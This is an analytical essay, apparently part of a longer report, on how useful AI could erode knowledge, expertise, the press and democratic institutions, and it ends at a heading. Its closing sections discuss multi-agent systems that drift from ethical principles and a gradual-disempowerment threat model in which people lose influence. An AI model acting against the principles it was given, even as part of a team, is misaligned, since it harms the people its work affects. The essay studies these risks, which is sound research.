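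Skills and shared knowledge can also decline when AI systems give good answers, because people have less reason to learn a subject, visit the sources or publish what they know. But AI systems learn from what people publish, and voters need some knowledge of their own to judge the answers and the government. Programmers may already be sharing less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the exchange leaves no public answer that other people can read or future models can learn from.

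Other evidence comes from schools, hospitals, scientific research and the press. Only the press bears directly on democracy, because voters rely on it to find out what officials do. The other cases are analogies that can show whether useful AI weakens skills or narrows shared knowledge, but not whether it makes people worse citizens.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have worked out how this process could feed on itself. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to everyone, such as how shares and bonds work. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one person's situation, such as when she wants to retire and how much risk she can bear. The process works as follows:

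1. A person studies in order to make a better decision for herself.
2. While working out what suits her, she also learns something about investments in general, which adds a little to what the community knows.
3. She gains almost nothing from that contribution, so she ignores it when deciding how much to study.
4. An AI adviser then tells her what suits her. The more accurate it is, the less she gains from studying, so she studies less.
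5. Everyone else does the same, and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. Context-specific knowledge is worth less without it, so that generation has even less reason to study.

Nobody in the model makes a mistake, and each person is better off with the AI adviser than without it, given the general knowledge they inherit.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge, X, by how precisely people can estimate the facts that matter to everyone. In slightly simplified notation, it changes from one generation to the next like this:

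Xₜ₊₁ = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (Xₜ + Cₜ)]

Cₜ is what generation t contributes by studying, and Σ² is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge outdated. If Σ² is 0.1, a community with a stock of 5 must contribute 5 each generation to stay there. If AI advice cuts contributions to 2, the next generation inherits about 4.1. The stock would settle at about 3.6 if contributions stayed at 2, but they fall further because studying has become less rewarding.

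Whether the decline ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for studying. The critical responsiveness is 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward reduces study by about 4%. Suppose very little general knowledge is left and that amount halves. The contributions needed to maintain it fall to a quarter of what they were, and the reward falls by about 29%. If the responsiveness is 2, people still study half as much as before, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they study only an eighth as much, and knowledge shrinks towards nothing.

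When responsiveness is above 4, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it as long as AI advice is only moderately accurate. Once accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge disappears, however much the community started with. When responsiveness is below 4, general knowledge does not disappear in this way, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In both cases, AI that is accurate enough eventually leaves people worse off than less accurate AI would.

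### Which assumptions produce the collapse?

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical. Nobody has measured whether people's efforts to learn respond as strongly as a collapse trap requires, which is one of the main criticisms in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The critical value of four is high compared with most estimates of how much working hours respond to pay, which are below one, although people may give up studying more readily than work. The critical value would be lower if shared knowledge fell faster than study did. For example, it would be two if halving study cut contributions to shared knowledge by three quarters.

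The model also assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but does not understand the disease. The assumption seems too strong for many decisions, since someone who knows nothing about bonds can still do well by following good advice to buy them.

A third assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in two ways. If AI also helps people pool what they know, their main result still holds as long as this benefit does not grow too quickly with the AI's accuracy. If AI produces new general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge can still settle at a low level but never reaches zero. The original assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems now prove new theorems and computers can check the proofs. The assumption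 is more reasonable for local news, because a chatbot cannot report what councillors said at a meeting that nobody attended or recorded.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never meet the next generation. Real communities include older people who teach younger ones, and people who enjoy learning for its own sake. They could preserve knowledge when most people have stopped studying, though they would still need someone willing to learn from them.

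The model fits politics less well than investment. An investor who chooses badly loses her own money, but one vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little personally from studying the candidates. Those who study them anyway may do so out of interest or a sense of duty. An accurate chatbot might not weaken these motives, and could help an interested voter learn more.

### Better practice, worse test scores

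*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a Turkish high school that tested whether AI help reduces learning. Students practised mathematics with ChatGPT, with a version modified to give hints like a tutor without giving away the answer, or without AI. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

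KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who used ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test on the same topic. Students who used a tutor version solved 127% more problems than students without AI and did about as well on the test. Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary version as a "crutch".

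If the objective was to help students solve the problems in front of them, ChatGPT met it, but it undermined the learning that practice is meant to produce. The tutor version helped even more with practice and avoided this loss, which suggests that the harm came from giving away answers and that AI help need not cause it. Neither tool improved learning, so a school that looked only at practice scores would have badly overestimated how much they were teaching its students.

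The Turkish trial covered one subject at one school and used a model from 2023. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper described by FutureEd, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking from which they learn. Democracy does not depend on every voter remembering trigonometry, so a more relevant test would be whether students who use AI in history lessons become worse at judging a politician's claims without it. The trial did not test this.

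### Doctors who get used to AI

Experienced professionals might lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

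A fall of six percentage points could mean that some patients later develop a cancer that their doctor might have prevented. But the study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been at lower risk, or detection may have varied with the season. Even without those problems, the fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

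A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, of at least five millimetres:

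| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. However, the figures for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about five points, and these doctors may never have come to rely on AI because it had not helped them find more polyps. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved trainees' later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

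Losing the ability to do a task without software matters most when the software fails or someone has to check it. For example, a benefits officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations but no longer assesses any cases herself may approve whatever the system recommends, and a claimant's right to human review would then offer little protection. These studies make that worry more plausible, but they are far too narrow to show that AI erodes expertise across all institutions.

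### More papers on fewer topics

In science, AI may benefit individual researchers while leading them to explore less as a group. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

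To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study.

The most likely reason for the narrower range is that AI needs data. A medical researcher who wants to use AI has good reason to study a disease with a million labelled scans rather than one with 200. If thousands of researchers make the same choice, the second disease gets less attention, even though each chose sensibly.

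The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and they make science narrower only if they replace more varied work that scientists would otherwise have done. The difference may also arise because ambitious scientists are drawn to both AI and popular topics, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Most of the period they studied came before large language models.

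AI can also broaden research by supplying missing data. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists previously had to work out through slow and expensive experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its release, basic research on proteins whose shape had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose shape was already known. This fits the explanation that researchers go where the data are, but in this case AI supplied data on neglected proteins.

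The link to democracy is indirect. Citizens pay for much of this research and may want answers to questions on which there is little data, such as why a rare illness is common in their town. A narrower range of research would serve them badly, but it would not in itself reduce their say in government.

### Search summaries and the press

News organisations have long relied on search engines to send them readers. Google now often shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, with its search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect on 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the overviews from some people at random, while others saw Google as usual. A third group used Google's conversational search, but many of them dropped out.

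Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it did not. In Agarwal and Sen's later figures, overviews reduced such clicks by 39.8% and increased searches with no clicks by 34.5%. The overviews' links to their sources attracted only about 8% of all clicks. People who saw overviews did not find their searches any better or easier, so websites lost visitors without a measurable gain for users. Some users may still have saved a few seconds without noticing.

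Google Search sent 40% fewer visits to publishers in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to data on hundreds of publishers from the analytics firm Chartbeat (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). The decline was twice as steep as in the previous year. In November, the publisher Ziff Davis reported a fall of about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Chatbots have not made up the difference. They supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views in 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*).

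AI Overviews probably do not explain the whole fall. If searches with and without overviews would otherwise produce similar numbers of clicks, losing 40% of clicks on the 42% of searches with overviews reduces the total by about 17%. Google was also showing overviews before July 2025, so the starting figure already included some of their effect. More frequent overviews, other AI tools and changes unrelated to AI could account for the rest. The experiment covered all kinds of websites, and news may differ. According to MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows*, breaking-news traffic roughly doubled between November 2024 and early 2026, partly because Google often answers such searches with links to news stories instead of an overview.

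Publishers can also lose visitors from Google without losing as many readers overall. Search Engine Land reports that publishers' total page views fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025, as more people came directly or through messages. The longer trend looks worse in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), which shows American visits to top news sites falling by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. However, the presidential election in November 2024 makes that fall look larger than it would from an ordinary month.

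Small publishers have lost the most search traffic, with visits falling by 60% over two years compared with 22% for large publishers, according to Chartbeat figures in Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers as Google search traffic drops 60%*. Small publishers that report news may be the only ones covering a particular council or court. In 2020, Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that American local governments had to pay more to borrow after a local newspaper closed, which they attributed to weaker scrutiny of officials' spending.

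The evidence that AI summaries reduce visits is strong, but it is less clear how many reporters have lost their jobs as a result. UCLA Anderson Review gives the example of Business Insider, which cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but that period began two years before Google launched AI Overviews. Nobody has traced a full case in which summaries led a newsroom to close and an official escaped scrutiny as a result. Each step is plausible, however, so summaries could damage accountability by answering questions well.

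A newspaper can offer AI summaries without losing readers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports a test in which The Washington Post gave some people who searched its site an AI answer with links to up to five of its articles. The answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the overlap in what they read, which could help them deliberate. But the Post owned both the search tool and the articles, so readers satisfied with the summary were still on its site.

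### Calculators, search engines and better designs

Most of the similar fears about calculators proved wrong. In 2003, Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that calculators did not hinder students' mathematical skills. Few people regret being unable to recite information they can look up, such as train times, though many worried that search engines would ruin our memories.

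These examples are reassuring about the decline of some skills, but much less so about the decline of sources. A calculator will give correct answers even if nobody does long division again, but a chatbot can explain this year's council budget only if someone has found out what is in it. Search engines sent readers to the sources they relied on, whereas an AI summary can use a newspaper's work without sending it any readers.

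People may also develop other skills in place of the ones they lose. A doctor who spends less effort looking for polyps might get better at treating them, and a programmer who no longer writes routine code might learn more about what users need. This is a good answer to worries about lost skills when the old skill was only a means to an end, but it is less convincing when people need that skill to use the new tool well. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the Turkish trial, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on AI as a crutch might never build the skills they need to use it effectively. Voting is different because self-rule requires people to form their own views. Someone who lets a chatbot choose her candidate has given up part of that, even if it chooses the one she would have picked.

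Better design could prevent some of the harm, as the tutor version of ChatGPT did. For a community at risk of collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues propose the more drastic step of suspending AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting the advice's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. It would also be hard to justify to a patient who got worse medical advice so that later generations would study more. Helping people share what they learn seems a better remedy, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model it always makes them better off. But a single worldwide AI system may be a poor way to do it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found in a separate model that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one area.

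Britain's competition authority has proposed letting news publishers keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring readers back, because Google can still show a summary based on other sources. They suggest making links much more prominent or paying publishers for their work. Payments could replace some of the lost advertising money, but publishers might then depend on Google for their income. Large publishers could also negotiate better terms than a small local paper, even if that paper is the only one covering local meetings.

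## Whether AI weakens democratic institutions by design

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think AI usually does this damage while working exactly as intended. How many readers a newspaper loses to AI summaries depends partly on how prominently Google shows its links, and how long a court's queue grows depends partly on how many judges the state employs, but Hartzog and Silbey think AI would damage institutions even if people got such details right.

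### The argument step by step

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" for the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, and "organisation" for the courts and hospitals that put them into practice. By "AI" they mean language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as content moderation. They focus on *affordances*, the features of a thing that invite some uses and discourage others, as the shape of a mug invites people to lift it. Their argument is roughly:

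1. Institutions last only if they can adapt and if people inside and outside them accept their authority.
2. For this they need experts who pass on what they know, decisions that people can question, and relationships that give people a common purpose.
3. AI erodes expertise, because it invites people to hand over the tasks from which they learn.
4. AI short-circuits decisions, because it hides rules inside software, where people cannot easily reconsider or resist them.
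5. AI isolates people, because it takes the place of dealings with colleagues, teachers and neighbours.
6. An institution that uses AI as designed therefore becomes rigid, loses its authority and eventually fails.

Some argue that expertise suffers whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to assess claims. If the AI is usually right, its success does harm, because the office stops hiring junior assessors and the senior ones retire without teaching anybody. If it is often wrong, the staff spend their days correcting it, but that harm comes from the AI's failure.

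Hartzog and Silbey's example about decisions is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. He decided the alarm was false and did not report an attack. They argue that an AI system could not show such courage, because it has nothing to lose. The story is a good reason to have a person assess a machine's output before a grave decision, but it does not show that the Soviet Union would have been safer without a warning system.

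The evidence on isolation is thinner. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work for the recipient. Of those workers, 42% came to trust the colleague who sent it less. Better AI might fix that. They worry more that people who turn to chatbots for company, or use AI agents to shop, will have fewer chances to learn to trust each other. They point out that a chatbot can help someone write a grievance, but settling it takes people willing to cooperate.

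They also claim that AI can only look backwards, because it depends on existing data, and that it rarely produces original ideas. AI systems have proved new theorems, which is evidence against this. But an institution also needs people who will tell a superior that a rule is wrong, and proving theorems doesn't show that AI can do that.

### A tax bill and a prison sentence

Hartzog and Silbey illustrate their argument most clearly with the rule of law, which they describe as predictable, transparent practices that stop the state from using its power arbitrarily. In one imagined case, the American tax authority demands $100,000 from someone. When she objects, officials reply that a new AI system found the debt. They do not know exactly how, but assume it is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. In the other, a judge gives someone convicted of fraud a far longer sentence than the prosecutor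 recommended, because an AI system has calculated that it best balances deterrence, rehabilitation and the other aims of punishment.

Like Danaher, they object to public decisions that nobody can explain, and they point out that nobody can tell whether the system would treat a similar person the same way. They add that some relevant facts, such as whether an offender has taken responsibility, require human judgement and cannot be reduced to statistics.

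The objection is weaker than it looks in the tax case. If the woman really owes the money, officials can show it from her accounts, whatever led them to look. It is unjust to collect the money without that proof, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with simple arithmetic. The objection is much stronger for prison sentences, because no document can prove that three years is right and ten months is wrong, and the judge's reasons are a large part of what makes a sentence legitimate.

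### Worse than what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026, and Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract. Perlman points out that any claim that AI damages institutions assumes a baseline, and that Hartzog and Silbey never quite state theirs. He thinks it is institutions as they ought to be, with courts that guarantee accountability, universities that pursue free inquiry and newspapers that keep watch on the powerful. Real institutions often fall short of this. He argues that for each institution they discuss, they either overstate the risks or miss ways in which AI could help. He does not predict that AI will do good overall, and regards predictions of either a "death sentence" or a utopia as simplifications.

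One of his examples, which Paul Horwitz quotes in a review for Jotwell, is people who cannot get a lawyer. For them, the realistic alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help. American debt cases show how badly the existing system can serve such people. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that more than 70% of defendants in these cases lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York provides a tick-box form, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay.

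Whether an AI system is judged to help or harm can depend on the baseline. Suppose 100 tenants in a town have a good defence against eviction. Those with a lawyer win 80% of the time, those with a chatbot 40%, and those with no help 20%. If ten tenants have lawyers and the rest have no help, 26 win. If all 100 tenants then use a chatbot instead, 40 win. But in a town where 50 of the 100 tenants start with lawyers, the same change reduces the number who win from 50 to 40.

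Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* discusses a working paper on American federal courts that seems to suggest AI is helping people without lawyers, but notes that the working paper does not conclude this. The response also argues that there is little evidence that legal technology for the public helps people.

Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time" and need fixing. They add that removing AI would not necessarily repair an institution, but that introducing it makes the institution weaker. This partly answers Perlman, because a fragile institution can still get worse. It also implies that they are comparing an institution that uses AI with the same flawed institution without it. That comparison would require them to count the harm that courts already do to people who lose by default and ask whether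 AI would reduce it, but they do not do this.

The fragility also makes it harder to blame AI for any later decline. Hartzog and Silbey themselves cite the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that Americans began to withdraw from community life in the 1960s. Horwitz adds that respect for roles and hierarchy was already weak at the New York Times in 2020, when reporters revolted against the opinion editor, who ran a separate department. He suggests that AI may be an "accelerant" on a house already on fire. If so, the fair comparison is with the condition the institution would have been in without AI, which may be worse than its condition today.

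Horwitz nevertheless thinks the baseline objection is somewhat beside the point. He reads Hartzog and Silbey as calling for precaution against a loss that might be catastrophic and irreversible, whereas Perlman wants to weigh harms and benefits in the ordinary way. Precaution makes sense for sentencing, where courts already have judges who can do the job, but it is harder to defend to a debtor who will lose in court next week without help understanding a form.

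### Scale, speed and opacity

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful version of the general claim. It defines *sociopolitical risks* as threats to collective self-determination, a society's capacity to work out its own interests and realise them through accountable institutions. These risks arise when AI changes the scale, speed and opacity of what institutions do. The paper assumes that every AI system does what its users intend and respects human values, and that AI assists people without replacing all of their work.

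Government can be treated as a loop in which people send in demands, officials process them, and the public responds to the results. A flood of AI-written letters can block the first stage, and software that nobody can inspect can undermine the others. In both cases, the institution keeps operating, but its decisions reflect less and less of what people asked for.

The loop can also fail if people consult the same few models and come to think alike. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a bridge is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, which follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose instead that they all ask the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each voter is now more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

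Voters share news and evidence, so they are never fully independent, and the real loss would be smaller. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that a newspaper's rivals can correct its errors in public, whereas people talk to AI assistants privately and throughout the day. However, they warn of the opposite danger, that assistants will strengthen whatever each user already believes, and concede that it is hard to predict which effect will dominate. Until somebody measures which effect is stronger, their theory could fit either a public that converges or one that polarises.

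Their account of opacity helps with the sentencing case. A language model can easily write reasons for a criminal sentence, but this alone does not answer Hartzog and Silbey, because nobody can yet reliably check that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. Human judges may also give reasons that are not their real ones, but institutions can test officials' explanations through means such as cross-examination and sworn testimony. An AI system can also make millions of decisions, too many for people to review one by one.

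A further risk comes from the companies that supply the models. Most countries cannot train the most advanced models, so their governments pay developers for access. The developer decides which requests a model refuses and which views it treats as reasonable. A ministry that drafts its policy options with such a model may adopt some of the developer's values without any vote on them. The risk would be smaller if the ministry could compare several models and change supplier easily.

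Researchers have proposed "Institutional Safety Levels", which would tie stricter safeguards to riskier uses. A court could let AI draft internal research memos with few restrictions. If it wanted AI to recommend bail or sentences, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, require a human to approve each decision and provide a way to appeal. This is more useful than a general warning because a court can see which uses to worry about. But the researchers have not tested whether the safeguards work, and a judge with 60 cases a day might approve every recommendation without reading it.

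### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Großmann's point that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective is part of a more general claim that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that it does not automatically carry over from the parts to the whole. Even an aligned group may do harm once it deals with people, institutions and changing incentives, so alignment has to be established again at each level.

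He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026), who compared individual AI agents with organisations of several agents. All the agents used models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a set of principles written by its developer, Anthropic. The organisations achieved business goals better, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well.

Großmann does not explain why in the summary, but dividing up a job could plausibly have this effect. Suppose a company asks a team of agents to collect overdue bills. One agent writes a firm letter, another identifies the customers most likely to pay, and a third chooses when to send it. Each task is acceptable on its own, but together the agents might send the firmest letters to frightened pensioners on the day their pensions arrive, a problem that a single agent doing the whole job might notice.

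Großmann cautions that such studies define alignment in different ways, and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The organisations in the experiment may have magnified small faults in their members. Business tasks are also very different from the work of courts and elections.

His conclusion is much weaker than Hartzog and Silbey's, and easier to defend. He argues that aligned systems do not guarantee a good outcome, not that they make a bad one likely. The same is true of people, since honest officials can together run an unjust system. Societies have audits, appeals and elections partly for that reason.

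### AI as a normal technology

That comparison with human organisations suggests that institutions might be able to manage AI as they have managed other things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes roughly this view. By "normal" they mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species with a future of its own. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) adds that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. It describes existing institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

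Normal technologies can do harm even when they work well. Curl and colleagues apply this idea to American law, where a case often depends on whether one side's lawyers are better than the other's. If AI doubles what both sides can produce, neither gains an advantage, and the judge has twice as much to read. Curl and colleagues suggest that something similar happened when documents became digital. Searching became easier, but lawyers could also demand far more files, or overwhelm their opponents with them. One association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

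Hartzog and Silbey would probably agree with this description, but they disagree about its consequences with Curl and colleagues, who think the outcome could be very different if the profession reformed its rules. This view also has more in common with Großmann's than the labels suggest. *AI safety is not a model property*, an earlier essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody can judge most safety questions by looking at a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it.

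Großmann agrees that people and institutions shape what AI does, but replies that institutions also change in response to AI, and that these changes can create new risks. The fees proposed for Germany's social courts would be one such change. He is right that adaptation does not guarantee a good result, but the technology does not determine the result either, because a state could hire more judges instead of charging fees.

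Hartzog and Silbey's argument more seriously challenges this view. If AI erodes the expertise and trust that institutions need to adapt, they may become worse at managing AI the longer they use it. They would then be a poor safeguard when people most needed one. This is still a hypothesis, since studies of doctors who got used to AI have had mixed results on whether their skills declined, and nobody has tracked a whole institution for a similar decline.

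### By design or under present incentives?

"By design" could mean that any AI system would weaken an institution that relied on it, or only that today's products do so when institutions are short of money and time. Hartzog and Silbey claim that AI does harm even in the best deployments, but much of their reasoning supports the second, weaker reading. They say financial pressure will lead institutions to replace people with AI that seems good enough. They expect protective rules to fail because people want to make money or finish quickly, and they base their conclusion partly on "current economic incentives".

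Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but narrows its claim. He wants the word "Generative" in its title because he thinks the criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. The podcast *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) covers the case for tools built for a particular institution, which would make little sense if all AI were equally destructive. The article's remedies include bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, along with electoral reform and local action. These would not be enough if ordinary use of AI were enough to destroy institutions.

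An experiment could separate the two readings. Suppose 90 benefits offices took part for five years:

- Thirty carry on without AI.
- Thirty adopt an AI system while managers cut staff and reward speed.
- Thirty adopt the same system but keep their staff, decide some claims without it every month, and have an official write the reasons for each refusal.

Once a year, researchers would switch off the software for a week and test how accurately the officials decided claims. They would also record how many refusals survived an appeal, whether new staff were learning the job, and how often offices changed rules that were not working. If both groups with AI declined compared with the group without it, that would suggest the harm comes from the design. If only the offices under pressure declined, incentives would be the better explanation. A fourth group with a purpose-built tool could show whether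 general-purpose products were the cause.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether AI weakens institutions. The closest evidence is about individuals. In one study, for example, Turkish students learned less with ordinary ChatGPT but not with a version that gave hints. This is evidence against the idea that AI help must erode skills, but a few mathematics lessons cannot show how five years of AI use would affect a benefits office.

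The remedy would depend on whether the design of AI or the incentives around it are at fault. If the design is at fault, institutions should keep AI out of their central work. If incentives are at fault, institutions could use AI safely with enough staff and time, but they would probably need laws or funding to make them do so, because it costs more than using AI without them. An office that could never afford the staff and time would have good reason to refuse the system in either case.

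For some tasks, however, the experiment would not measure what matters. A benefits office exists to pay people what they are owed, so if AI helps it do that accurately and fairly, the officials' loss of practice may be acceptable. But a jury exists partly so that citizens decide together whether to convict someone. An AI system that replaced the jurors would take that decision away from citizens even if its verdicts were better, whereas one that helped jurors find a passage in the evidence would leave the decision with them.

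## Whether successful AI could leave people without influence over their institutions

Hartzog and Silbey fear that AI will weaken institutions. Institutions could also stay strong, or even work better than before, but stop responding to the public because they no longer need it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

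Under one definition, people are disempowered when they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment. *Domination* is being under another's illegitimate power, *incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. People could be disenfranchised in this sense and still live in comfort.

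### Why institutions might stop needing people

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content.
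3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes this dependence.
4. The pressures that kept institutions responsive then weaken. A strike achieves little, for example, if software can do the strikers' jobs.
5. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people did.
6. Losses in one sphere cause losses in the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend more on lobbying and advertising.
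7. People could therefore lose influence over all these systems, perhaps permanently.

The economy depends on people as workers and consumers. About 60% of America's national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, mostly from working. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how badly its followers fared.

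In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can no longer afford food or energy, and humanity may die out. The argument about democracy does not depend on that outcome.

### A country that no longer taxes work

Suppose a government raises 100 billion euros a year, including 80 billion from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If it spends 5 billion on a training scheme that raises wages by 20 billion, and collects 30% of the increase, it gets 6 billion back. The scheme is therefore worth funding even if ministers care nothing about the trainees. A month-long general strike would cost the government about 6.7 billion in these taxes, so it also has a good financial reason to listen to strikers.

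AI then takes over most of the work. Fifteen years later, the government raises 200 billion a year, but only 10 billion of it comes from workers. The training scheme now raises wages by 2 billion and returns 600 million. A month-long strike costs the government about 800 million, or 0.4% of revenue, compared with 6.7% before.

| Change | Why it counts as a success | What citizens lose |
|---|---|---|
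| Companies replace staff with AI | Costs fall and output rises | Most of the power to strike |
| The government taxes AI profits instead of wages | Revenue doubles | The government's financial interest in their skills |
| The government pays everyone an income | Nobody is poor | An income that the government does not control |
| Ministries and police use AI | Services improve and crime falls | Officials who might refuse an unjust order |

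Paying everyone an income to replace lost wages makes people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be the only way to get ahead.

Suppose the government then cuts the payment by a fifth to buy computing power for its armed forces, because a rival country is doing the same. Citizens can still vote for another party, but if every serious party fears the rival, a new government may keep the cut. If a government lost an election and refused to leave, citizens would need soldiers and officials to disobey it, but software would be doing many of those jobs.

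Every AI system in this scenario does what its operator wants, so better alignment with operators would not prevent citizens from losing influence. It might even speed up that loss, since companies and ministries would hand over more work to systems they could trust. This is a failure of social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit use the term, because citizens' loss of influence is not part of any operator's objective.

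Restraint by a single company or country would not help much either. A company that kept its staff instead of replacing them with AI would lose customers to cheaper rivals, and a country that limited AI might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to keep people from losing influence.

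### Do governments listen only to people they need?

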